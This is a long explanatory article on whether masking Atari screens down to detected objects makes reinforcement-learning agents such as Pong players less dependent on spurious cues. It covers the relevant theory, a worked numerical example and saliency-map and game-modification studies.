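# Do object-centric masked inputs make reinforcement-learning agents rely less on spurious visual cues?

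## Pixels, masks and spurious cues: the question and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards rather than from examples of correct moves. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to take actions that tend to lead to high rewards more often. In the 2010s researchers combined this method with neural networks that process images, and an agent can now learn a video game from little more than the screen and the score.

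A reinforcement-learning agent trained on pixels starts without knowing what on the screen matters. The ball, a patch of background and another player's position may all correlate with success during training, and the agent may learn to act on the wrong one. It then plays well until the background changes or the other player behaves differently. One proposed remedy is to detect the objects first and give the agent only a masked image, in which everything else is blank or each object appears as a plain shape. Much of the controlled evidence on whether this helps comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Pong, the simplest of these games, is enough to introduce most of the terms.

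### How an agent learns from a screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the arrangement that later work on these games largely follows. Play proceeds in steps. At each step the agent picks an action from the game's legal set. The emulator, the software that imitates the console, then updates the game and draws a new screen. The agent receives that screen as its observation and the change in score as its reward. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

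R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point that arrives immediately. The return has to include future rewards because a reward can come long after the action that earned it, thousands of steps later in some games.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle and the computer the left, according to the *Pong* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard Atari research software. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. A game goes to 21 points, so final scores run from −21 to 21. The agent has six actions, which in practice amount to moving up, moving down and staying put.

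Standard agents do not receive the full screen, which is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. To save computation, Mnih and colleagues turned each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cut out a square of 84 by 84 that roughly covers the playing area. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the same steps, and the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists greyscale images of 84 by 84 among its default settings. A single frame does not show motion, such as which way the ball is travelling in Pong, so the agent receives the last four frames in a stack. It usually sees only every fourth screen that the console draws and repeats its last action in between, so a stack covers about a fifth of a second of play. Each stack contains 4 × 84 × 84, or 28,224, brightness values.

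A convolutional network takes this stack as input. Its first layers slide small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a spot or an edge does so anywhere on the screen. In the version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three such layers feed an ordinary layer of 512 units, and the network outputs one number per action. No part of the network is designed to separate the ball from the wall behind it. A pixel agent is an agent whose network receives the screen image with no objects picked out.

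Three training algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains the network to predict the return that follows each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction apart from occasional random moves.
- C51 is a descendant of DQN that predicts a probability distribution over returns where DQN predicts a single average.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how far any one update can shift them.

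### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A causal cue is a feature that the right action depends on. In Pong, the height of the approaching ball is a causal cue, because the paddle must be at that height to return the ball. A spurious cue is a visible feature that correlates with the right action during training but does not make that action right. A shortcut is a policy that earns reward in training by following a spurious cue.

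Spurious cues can appear in different parts of the image. In a driving game, for example, the same tree might always come into view just before a left-hand bend. An agent could learn to steer left when it sees the tree and never use the road. The tree is a background cue, and the shortcut fails if the designer moves it.

Colour cues belong to the objects themselves. In Freeway, another Atari game, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic. The cars come in different colours, which have no effect on the rules, but a network could still learn to associate a particular shade with waiting. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe this as the simple form of shortcut learning, in which a network associates specific pixel values with actions. Greyscale conversion offers little protection, since cars of different colours mostly become different greys.

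In the third case, another object carries the cue. Pong is the standard example. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the game's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle therefore stays close to the ball's height. An agent could place its own paddle by watching the opponent's, a policy known in this literature as the Pong shortcut.

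In Pong, the opponent's paddle is a spurious cue for where the ball is but a causal cue for where to aim, because the agent can use it to hit the ball where the opponent cannot reach it. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the particular decision, which is one reason nobody can list the harmless objects in a game and delete the rest.

The score in the original game also doesn't show which cue an agent follows, because an agent that watches either the paddle or the ball may win as long as the two move together. An experimenter has to break that correlation to tell the two agents apart.

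### One Pong frame, six inputs

Every masked input depends on an extractor, the program or model that finds the objects before the agent sees anything. For Atari games, the usual extractor is OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a software package built for the purpose. It can find objects by filtering the screen for known colours or by reading their positions from the console's memory, which is faster and also catches objects that blink or overlap. *OCAtari* defines an object as a small element the agent can interact with. By that definition, Pong has three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles. The two score counters form a separate group of display elements, which the user can filter out, and the walls count as background.

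*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), a masking study known as OCCAM, compares six inputs using this extractor. A hypothetical example is a single frame in which the ball is crossing the middle of the court towards the agent and the extractor has filtered out the score counters.

The pixel input is the shrunken greyscale frame described above. It keeps the court, the walls, the counters, the paddles and the ball, each with its own brightness. It loses colour and some fine detail, and the lost detail matters for the ball, which is only a few pixels across.

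An object mask is the same greyscale frame after the extractor has blanked everything that is not an object. In Pong, the ball and paddles keep their places, shapes and shades, but the walls disappear. That is a small loss, because the walls never move and an agent can learn from experience where the ball bounces. The loss matters more in other games, such as MsPacman, where the maze also counts as background and the agent has to find its way through corridors that the mask has erased.

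A binary mask replaces every object with a filled box of 1s and sets all other pixels to 0. The Pong frame becomes two upright bars and a small block, with no shade, outline or label to identify whose bar is whose. The network can still identify the objects in Pong, because the agent's paddle is always on the right and the ball is always the smallest box. The loss is more serious in MsPacman, where a ghost's colour shows whether it is dangerous or edible. Colour is a causal cue in that game, and a binary mask removes it along with any spurious ones.

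A class mask restores some of this information. Each box takes a value that stands for its kind of object, so the ball might appear as light grey, the agent's paddle as mid-grey and the opponent's as dark grey. These values don't depend on the colours on the original screen, so a repainted opponent's box keeps the same value, provided that the extractor still recognises the opponent. The extractor must therefore be able to classify objects as well as locate them.

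Object channels, which Blüml and colleagues call planes, hold the same information in a different layout. Each kind of object gets a separate binary image. The Pong frame becomes three images with one box in each, and a stack of four frames becomes twelve images. Overlapping boxes for different kinds of object stay distinct, whereas they would merge in a single binary mask. The input grows with the number of kinds of object, which makes training slower in games that have many.

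The object list (or semantic vector) replaces the image entirely. In the version Delfosse and colleagues used to test OCAtari, it contains the horizontal and vertical position of each moving object in the last two frames. For Pong this comes to twelve numbers instead of 28,224. Other versions add size, orientation or further properties. The list keeps exact positions, and the change between the two frames gives speed and direction, but the spatial layout is lost. In an image, the ball and the paddle are next to each other just before they touch, and one filter can cover both. A network that reads a list has to work out that they are close by comparing numbers. The order of the list also has to stay the same. If the third pair of numbers gave the ball's position throughout training, it has to keep doing so afterwards. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore includes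 a test that shuffles the order of the objects. One of the agents in its comparison has a fixed number of places in its list and cannot handle a scene with more objects than that.

The table sets the six inputs against the three sorts of spurious cue.

| Input | Background cue | Colour cue | Cue carried by another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | stays | stays, as a shade of grey | stays |
| Object mask | deleted | stays, as a shade of grey | stays |
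| Binary mask | deleted | deleted | stays |
| Class mask | deleted | deleted | stays |
| Object channels | deleted | deleted | stays |
| Object list | deleted | deleted, unless the list includes colour | stays |

The last column matters most. A mask can remove a misleading background, and most masks can remove a misleading colour. The agent cannot rely on what never reaches its network, so masking prevents reliance on these cues almost by definition, as long as the extractor works. The opponent's paddle, however, is an object, so all of these inputs preserve it, and its position remains as good a guide to the ball as it was on the original screen. Masking can make an agent less dependent on the paddle only by changing what the network finds easy to learn, and only an experiment can show whether this happens. Much writing on object-centric agents treats the two cases as a single problem of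 "spurious correlations", so success with one can be mistaken for success with the other.

### Changed games and scores

In the experiments, researchers alter a game after training and measure how the agent's score changes. An appearance change alters how the scene looks but not the rules, while a game-logic change alters how objects behave or how the level is laid out. HackAtari, the collection of altered games that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2024, makes both kinds of change by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs, because the games' source code is not public. In Freeway, setting the memory cells for the cars' colours to zero turns every car black, which is an appearance change. Overwriting the cells that control the cars' movement can make them all travel at the same speed, which is a game-logic change. In Pong, the best-known game-logic change is Lazy Enemy, in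 which the opponent stands still while the ball moves towards the agent.

The two sorts of change are not always easy to separate. A Pong variant called Hidden Enemy hides the opponent's paddle from the agent but leaves the rules unchanged, so strictly speaking it is a change of appearance. In the OCCAM study, Blüml and colleagues reasonably discuss it together with Lazy Enemy, since both variants remove a cue that an object provides.

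A zero-shot test places the trained agent in the changed game with no further training, so the result reflects what the agent learned in the original game. If the score falls, the agent may have relied on the feature that changed, or the new version may simply be harder. To rule out the second explanation, Blüml and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on human and machine play, concentrate on simplifications, meaning changes under which people do at least as well as before. This precaution is sensible but incomplete. A road full of parked cars is trivial for a person but may look unlike anything the network encountered in training, so the agent can fail without having followed any identifiable spurious cue.

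Raw scores do not compare well across games, because a good result is 21 in Pong and several thousand in MsPacman. The OCCAM study uses two ways of putting them on a common scale. The human-normalised score places the agent between random play and a human expert:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game, a human expert earns 1,100 and the agent earns 850. The agent's normalized score is (850 − 100) / (1,100 − 100), or 0.75. A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches the expert.

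The game-normalised score compares the agent with itself:

game-normalised score = score in the changed game / score in the original game

If the same agent earns 425 points after the cars turn black, it has kept half of its points, so its game-normalised score is 425 / 850, or 0.5. Its score on the human scale falls from 0.75 to 0.325, assuming the random and human scores are the same in both versions. Blüml and colleagues make that assumption for the human score in OCCAM, and acknowledge that the correct procedure would be to test people on the changed games.

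The game-normalised score is the more direct measure of robustness, but it has no fixed floor. In the example, an agent that presses buttons at random would score 100 / 850, or about 0.12. In Pong, where scores can be negative, an agent that drops from 21 to 0 is still drawing with its opponent, but its game-normalised score of 0 looks like total failure. Total failure in Pong is a score of −21, which gives a ratio of −1.

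## Theory: why agents learn the wrong cue, and what a mask can remove

Testing an agent in a changed game can reveal that it relied on the wrong feature, but does not explain why. Researchers have proposed three causes, which are the images, the agent's own behaviour and the way neural networks learn, and all three can affect the same agent at once. The distinction matters for masking because a mask changes only the images.

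### Observational overfitting

Overfitting means learning details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term observational overfitting for overfitting that occurs when a task's rules stay the same and only its appearance varies. Its motivating example was an agent that relied partly on the on-screen timer to play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog.

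Their model starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a video game, the state s might be the coordinates of every object. The agent never receives s itself. It receives an observation:

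φ(s, θ) = h(f(s), g(s, θ))

The function f produces the part of the picture that looks the same in every version of the task, such as the player and the monsters. The function g produces the part that varies, such as the scenery, and h joins the two parts. The label θ identifies the version, like a level number. Both f and g take the state as input, so the scenery in this model also carries information about the state, and an agent could play a level well using the scenery alone as long as that level never changed.

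Training uses a limited number of levels from a much larger population. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the expected return over the whole population. A policy that ignores g earns the same return on every level, so its gap is zero.

To see why training may miss that policy, Song and colleagues analysed the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem. The state is a list of numbers, the policy is a table of weights, and the agent's penalty grows with the square of the state and of its actions. Both f and g scramble the state without losing any information, so on a single level the agent can recover the state from the stable features, the scenery or any mixture of the two. Every mixture performs equally well in training, so the data don't show which one will work on other levels.

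In a one-step version, where the right action cancels the current state, the mixture that training reaches can be calculated. Suppose there are m training levels and the scenery of each is unrelated to that of the others. The solution with the smallest weights then takes m/(m + 1) of its action from the stable features and 1/(m + 1) from the scenery. The split is even with one level and 90% to 10% with nine. On a new level, the part of the action that comes from the scenery is noise.

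The usual case is less favourable than this, because networks normally start from random weights and learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to improve performance on the training levels. Some of the initial weights apply to patterns that never occur in those levels, so training doesn't correct them, and they disturb the agent's actions on a new level. Song and colleagues proved that a generalisation gap must therefore exist in this setting, although more training levels reduce it.

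In their experiments on the full problem with many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery features. Most of the pixels in a typical game are background, so this is a reason to expect some benefit from masks. The network's design also mattered. When the researchers hid the stable features and left only the scenery, the small convolutional network common in Atari research could memorise 30 levels of one task but not 50. The largest of their three convolutional networks could not memorise even two.

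Song and colleagues treat each level as a separate MDP, but Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the levels are different regions of one MDP, which makes the problem ordinary overfitting. Under either view, a standard Atari game is an extreme case because it has only one appearance, so training only on ordinary Pong is like training on a single level. The exact half-and-half split need not carry over to a deep network, but the underlying difficulty does. If two features always vary together, an agent cannot learn from the training data which one matters.

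### Policy confounding

An agent can also create a misleading correlation through its own behavior. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles into a routine, it repeatedly encounters the same sequences of events, and features that were unrelated at the start of training begin to occur together.

Their account describes a state as a set of variables and a representation as a rule for keeping some of them and dropping the rest. Four definitions build on this:

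- A Markov representation keeps enough to predict the reward and the next represented state, whatever the current state and whatever action the agent takes.
- A minimal representation is a Markov representation that would stop being Markov if it lost any more variables.
- A π-Markov representation has to make correct predictions only in the states that a particular policy π visits and for the actions that π takes there.
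- A π-minimal representation is a π-Markov representation with no variable to spare.

For every policy and every minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no variables beyond those in the minimal one, and for some policies it needs fewer (Proposition 1 of the paper). An agent that never moves needs no variables, because it always receives the same reward in the same place.

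The Frozen T-Maze shows how a good policy can have this effect. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the left end of a small maze, then has to travel to the right end and choose between a green goal and a purple goal. It gains 1 point for choosing the matching goal, loses 1 point for choosing the wrong one and loses 0.1 points for every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the signal. The minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

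Early in training, the agent wanders, and its location is unrelated to the signal. Later it learns to move up after green and down after purple before heading for the goal. An agent on the upper path must then have seen green, so its network can use location instead of the signal without losing any reward. After the first step, the π-minimal representation is the location alone.

Suau and colleagues define the resulting error by comparing observation with intervention. Let Φ(s) be the variables that the representation keeps. A policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

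R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent's routine has brought it to Φ(s). On the right, the "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) by force, whatever the agent's history. An agent that reaches the green goal by its routine always earns 1 point. An agent that someone places there may earn 1 point or lose 1, depending on the signal. The paper's main theorem is that a π-Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal one always has this defect.

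To test the idea, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide between the upper and lower paths. All the resulting positions were also possible in the original maze. PPO agents at first improved in both mazes, but their returns in the icy one fell once they had settled into a routine. DQN agents, which train on stored experience that still includes their early exploration, continued to do well. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's performance on the ice declined too. Random actions helped by breaking up the routine. PPO no longer deteriorated when the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones, although this failed in another of the test environments.

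Masking offers little protection against this kind of habit. The agent's location in the maze is an object's position, which every mask keeps. It is also a causal cue, because the agent needs it to navigate. The problem is what the network has stopped remembering. The Pong shortcut exists mainly because the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. At most, policy confounding could strengthen that correlation, if a settled style of play made the paddle and ball separate less often.

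A standard part of many training algorithms may weaken such habits. Algorithms such as PPO adjust the probability of each action in proportion to a measure of how well it turned out. One possible measure is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts V(s), the average return the policy expects from that state. Researchers usually subtract V because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that it has a further effect when the network's representation has dropped a variable. V then averages over all the states that look alike to the network, and the advantage becomes

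A(s, a) = (1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − Q′)

where P is the share of this state and action among all the look-alikes, and Q′ is the average Q-value of the others. For a routine move P is close to 1, so the advantage is close to zero. A rare combination keeps almost its full weight.

Suau uses an example called Key2Door. The agent starts near a key at the left of a corridor and has to carry it to a door at the right. Reaching the door earns 1 point with the key and nothing without it. Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell, so it could learn to move right in that cell without checking whether it has the key. Moving right there has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so updates based on Q-values reinforce the move when the agent has the key and do nothing when it doesn't. The corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695, so the rare mistake has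 the larger effect. Once the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994.

In three small environments, PPO agents trained on advantages handled disruptions that caused agents trained on Q-values to fail. This seems to conflict with the earlier failure of PPO, which normally uses advantages. Suau attributes that failure to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which can make a batch of tiny, routine advantages count as much as an informative one. Agents with this rescaling did fail the Key2Door test. The evidence is narrow because it comes from environments built to expose the problem. The formula also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from actual play. Subtracting V leaves the exact average update unchanged, so the benefit depends on training with limited samples.

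The choice between DQN and PPO may also matter because the two algorithms can learn different internal representations. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained both on a maze, using networks that were identical up to the output layers. Positions with equivalent roles in the maze produced similar activity in the DQN network, while positions that called for the same action produced similar activity in the PPO network. A third algorithm, which predicts returns like DQN but learns from fresh experience like PPO, resembled DQN. Stored experience therefore did not cause the difference here, although it clearly mattered in the icy maze. The two studies measured different things, so both results can hold. The OCCAM study trained all its masked agents with PPO, so its findings may not fully apply to DQN.

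### Ease of decoding

If two features predict the right answer about equally well, something else must determine which one a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Large or high-contrast features are more available than small or faint ones, and features the network can read directly are more available than those it has to compute in several steps.

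They tested the distinction on artificial data with two features, each of which pointed to one of two classes. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The other was less reliable but stronger in the input. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which sometimes uses the less reliable feature too. They defined shortcut bias as any reliance on that feature beyond the best classifier's. Networks showed this bias when the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased, while purely linear models showed relatively little bias.

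A mathematical analysis of two-layer networks gave a matching result. Let a be a feature's availability and μ a quantity that rises with its predictivity. A linear network has no bias towards available features, but a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. It can therefore be more sensitive to a highly available feature than to a more predictive one. The proof uses several approximations. It shows the direction of the bias but doesn't usefully estimate its size in a full-scale network.

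In images, a cue can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The classifier relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. With photographs of birds against landscapes, shrinking the background or removing its colour made classifiers better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings. The bird results support masking quite directly when the spurious cue is in the background.

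It is less certain that the theory applies to Pong. The opponent's paddle covers more pixels than the ball, so it is plausibly the more available cue. In the OCCAM study, Blüml and colleagues use the theory to explain why masked agents coped better with an opponent that stood still. They suggest that masking, together with the local filters of a convolutional network, makes the ball easier to use as a feature because the ball, unlike the opponent's paddle, touches the agent's paddle. However, they did not measure availability, and area alone cannot explain the result, because an object mask does not change the size or brightness of the ball or the opponent's paddle. Masking may instead help by removing surroundings that made the small ball hard to pick out.

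More data may not solve the problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule and the information needed to correct its errors. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than a simple shortcut but saves 0.01 bits of corrections per example. The complex rule gives a shorter total description only after 100,000 examples. If the shortcut almost never fails in training, the saving per example is tiny, and the learner needs far more data before it switches. In this theory, more data can also make reliance on an unreliable cue more likely, when that cue is the more complex one.

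The strength of the correlation matters as well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in experiments that a spurious feature became more available as its correlation with the right answer rose, so availability and correlation are not fully independent. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which studies agents that learn when to use software tools through reinforcement learning, shortcuts based on superficial prompt cues largely disappeared once the correlation fell below about 80%. That threshold may not hold for images. In any case, Pong's opponent follows the ball by design, so the correlation in the normal game is too strong for this effect to help an agent much.

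### Four effects of a mask

A mask is a function m applied to the image before the agent receives it. In the notation of Song and colleagues, the agent's input changes from φ(s, θ) to m(φ(s, θ)). If this input is the same for every θ, the agent behaves identically on every level and the generalisation gap disappears. A blank screen also meets that condition, so a useful mask must keep the information that the right action depends on. There are four cases, depending on what m keeps and how it finds it.

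**The mask deletes the spurious cue.** *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect clearly in a task without images, where agents balance a pole on a moving cart. A standard PPO agent received four numbers that describe the cart and pole, plus eight that hinted at the best action during training but became noise in the test. Its average score fell from 416 in training to 15 in the test. An agent that received only the four real measurements scored 500 in both. With a heavier pole, however, the agent without the hints scored only 346 in training, against 490 for the agent that had them, so removing a shortcut can make the original task harder to learn. The experimenters also knew exactly which numbers to remove, whereas people masking images rarely know exactly which pixels to remove.

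**The mask keeps the spurious cue when the cue is itself an object.** The opponent's paddle in Pong is an example. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a small task with the same structure. The agent sees two variables, X and Z, and Z accompanies reward without causing it. Ordinary agents learned to rely on Z and performed worse when the experimenters held it at zero. The paper's proposed remedy leaves Z in the input and has the agent learn which variables cause which.

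**The mask deletes a causal cue.** Two states that require different actions may then produce the same masked image, and the policy has to treat them alike. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and must avoid the banks, which the OCCAM masks remove. Masked agents still scored about 8,000 in the normal game, slightly more than the pixel agent, because the river always follows the same course and they could memorise it. Without the banks in view, they depended on that memorised route, so when the researchers straightened the river, their scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,900, while the pixel agent still scored about 6,700. The loss is sometimes less serious because a stack of frames can restore some of the missing information. For example, the change in a skier's position between frames shows the skier's direction.

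**The extractor can let the cue through.** A masked image may contain no colour and still depend on colour, because the extractor used colour to decide where to draw the boxes. If an extractor misses dark cars at night, the agent can infer from the missing boxes that it is night, and repainting a car can remove it from the agent's input. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that an extractor may misidentify or omit objects. An extractor that reads positions from the console's memory avoids the colour problem, but this is rarely possible outside emulated games. A robot's extractor has to work from the camera image, which includes the spurious cues.

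### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a mask could help even when the misleading object remains. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured in Pong.

Suppose the agent has to estimate the ball's height, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Its reading of the ball has random error with a variance of 0.04, perhaps because the ball is small and the background cluttered. It can also use the height of the opponent's paddle, which matches the ball's height with an error variance of only 0.01. The errors are independent of each other and of the ball's height.

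Least squares minimises the average squared error by weighting each source by its precision (1 divided by its error variance). The precisions are 25 for the ball and 100 for the paddle, and the ball's own variance adds 1, for a total of 126. The weights are therefore 25/126 (about 0.20) for the ball and 100/126 (about 0.79) for the paddle. The average squared error is 1/126 (about 0.008).

Now let the paddle move independently of the ball, with a variance of 1, while the agent keeps its old weights. The error becomes

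(1 − 0.20)² + 0.20² × 0.04 + 0.79² ≈ 1.27

The first term arises because the agent gives the ball too little weight, the second because it reads the ball imperfectly, and the third because the paddle makes irrelevant movements. An agent that ignored both the ball and the paddle and always guessed 0 would have an error of 1, so relying on the shortcut is now worse than using no information.

The table compares this agent with three alternatives, each of which learns its weights while the paddle still tracks the ball.

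| Input | Weight on ball | Weight on paddle | Error while paddle tracks ball | Error once paddle is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 1.27 |
| Paddle removed | 0.96 | none | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Ball error cut to 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Both errors cut by a factor of 16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 1.28 |

Removing the paddle protects the agent completely, but it raises the error in the original game almost fivefold. In real Pong it would also remove information the agent needs for aiming. Making the ball reading more precise keeps the paddle in view and still cuts the post-change error from 1.27 to about 0.08, because the ball becomes the better cue and the agent relies mostly on it.

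As the last row shows, if a mask made both sources more accurate by the same factor, the weights would hardly change and the agent would remain as vulnerable as before. A mask has to make the reading of the ball more accurate relative to what the paddle reveals about the ball's position. This may be possible in Pong because a clean image could make the reading of the ball almost exact, while part of the paddle's error comes from its imperfect tracking of the ball, which no improvement in the image can remove.

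The calculation uses least squares, which weights each source only by how well it predicts the answer. It leaves out the bias that Hermann and colleagues describe, in which a deep network may give extra weight to a feature that is easy to extract. A larger paddle could therefore keep influencing the network even after the ball has become the more accurate predictor.

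## How pixel agents have been shown to use irrelevant features

Theory explains how an agent could come to depend on an irrelevant feature, but not whether a particular trained agent does. To find out, some researchers examine the network to see which parts of the screen influence the agent's actions, while others change the game and measure how the agent's play changes. Changing the game gives stronger evidence, although a drop in score is harder to interpret than it may seem.

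### Saliency maps and the Sonic agent

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the screen that shows which pixels most influence a network's output. Gradient methods compute the map from how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Perturbation methods alter part of the image, for example by blurring it, and measure how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share.

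Song and colleagues used perturbation maps in the Sonic experiment that motivated their theory of observational overfitting. They trained agents on 47 levels, with a reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. The maps highlighted the score and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these are plausibly linked to reward, because the timer advances as the agent gets through a level and the scenery scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards.

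Two further experiments strengthened the case. Agents shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard therefore held enough information to master the training levels, presumably because an agent could memorise what to do at each reading. This does not prove that agents shown the full screen used the scoreboard, so the researchers also trained agents with only the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle. The average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

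The black rectangle is a hand-made mask over a single spurious cue, and it produced a gain of only 8% to 11%. The clouds and textures remained visible, and the new levels also had new layouts, which no mask would make familiar.

### Attention to objects during training

Most published saliency maps show a few frames from one finished agent, and readers have to interpret them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the maps to measure the share of the network's attention that goes to each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They chose 50 frames in which every object was visible and none overlapped, labelled each object's pixels, and added up the relevance that fell on them. They used the same frames throughout training, so any shift in the shares had to come from changes in the network's weights.

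Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms: DQN, its relative QR-DQN, PPO, and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Early in training, attention shifted in much the same way in all the agents, from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play improved. By the end, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

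The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little attention, and none of the algorithms performed worse. This control makes the experiment convincing because it shows that the damage came from recolouring something the network used, not from recolouring in itself.

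The finding about DQN may not hold for every DQN agent. Beylier and colleagues traced part of DQN's focus on the bricks to its store of past experience, but the agents they compared differed in both learning rule and settings. When Blüml and colleagues turned every brick red in tests on a different set of trained agents, DQN's average score did not fall (123 before, 144 after). The score of a variant called i-DQN dropped from 259 to 103, while PPO's again held steady (391 before, 413 after). The two studies may have used different colours, but these results do not support a general claim that DQN depends on the colour of the bricks.

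Agents can also attend to an object that has no value. Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with a second ball that never earned or lost a point. A2C agents gave it some attention throughout training. In controlled trials where agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly chose the one they had attended to more, but they sometimes went after the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference. An object mask would keep both balls, so it could not prevent this mistake.

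In a third experiment, which did not use a video game, the agent controlled a simulated arm and had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. When the buttons stayed in place, agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision. Agents trained with buttons in shifting positions focused more on the buttons but did far worse at the task, scoring about −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. The comparison therefore supports the idea that agents overfit to arm position, but it does not show a successful alternative.

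### What a map leaves open

A saliency map shows which parts of the image an agent attends to, but not how it uses them. Heavy attention to the bricks in Breakout could mean that the network tracks which ones are left to help it aim, or that its actions depend on their colour. The map is the same in both cases, so it takes a change in the bricks' colour to tell them apart. Blüml and colleagues make the same point about Pong, where maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles even if the agent is using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

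Maps also have technical problems. They respond to an object's size, colour and edges, and different methods can give different maps for the same network. Beylier and colleagues therefore repeated their main results with other methods. Their measure also depends on a predefined list of objects, so it would miss an unlabelled cue, such as a cloud.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen set out the general criticism in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), which treats every interpretation of a saliency map as a hypothesis to be tested. If an agent responds to a feature, then changing only that feature in the game should alter the agent's behaviour in a predictable way. Such tests were rare in earlier work. According to Beylier and colleagues, the review by Atrey and colleagues found experimental support for only 7% of the claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. A map can help researchers choose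 what to change, as in the Sonic and Breakout studies, but they still have to make the change to show that the agent relies on that feature.

### Changing only the look

The simplest intervention is to change the game's appearance. A player who recognises the objects has no reason to do worse, so if the agent's score falls, the cause must lie in how its network processes the image. A lower score does not show whether the agent had been using the altered feature as a guide, because the new pixels may only have disturbed filters that learned to find the ball against one particular background.

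Studies that vary the background measure robustness, but not all of them test for a spurious cue. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) tested trained Atari agents against abrupt changes of background. Song and colleagues point out that the new backgrounds in such benchmarks have little or no connection with progress in the game. An agent that fails there has been distracted by something unfamiliar. Song and colleagues' own design does test for a spurious cue, because the background varies with the state of the game. The agent can therefore learn to follow the background, and failure on a new level is evidence that it did.

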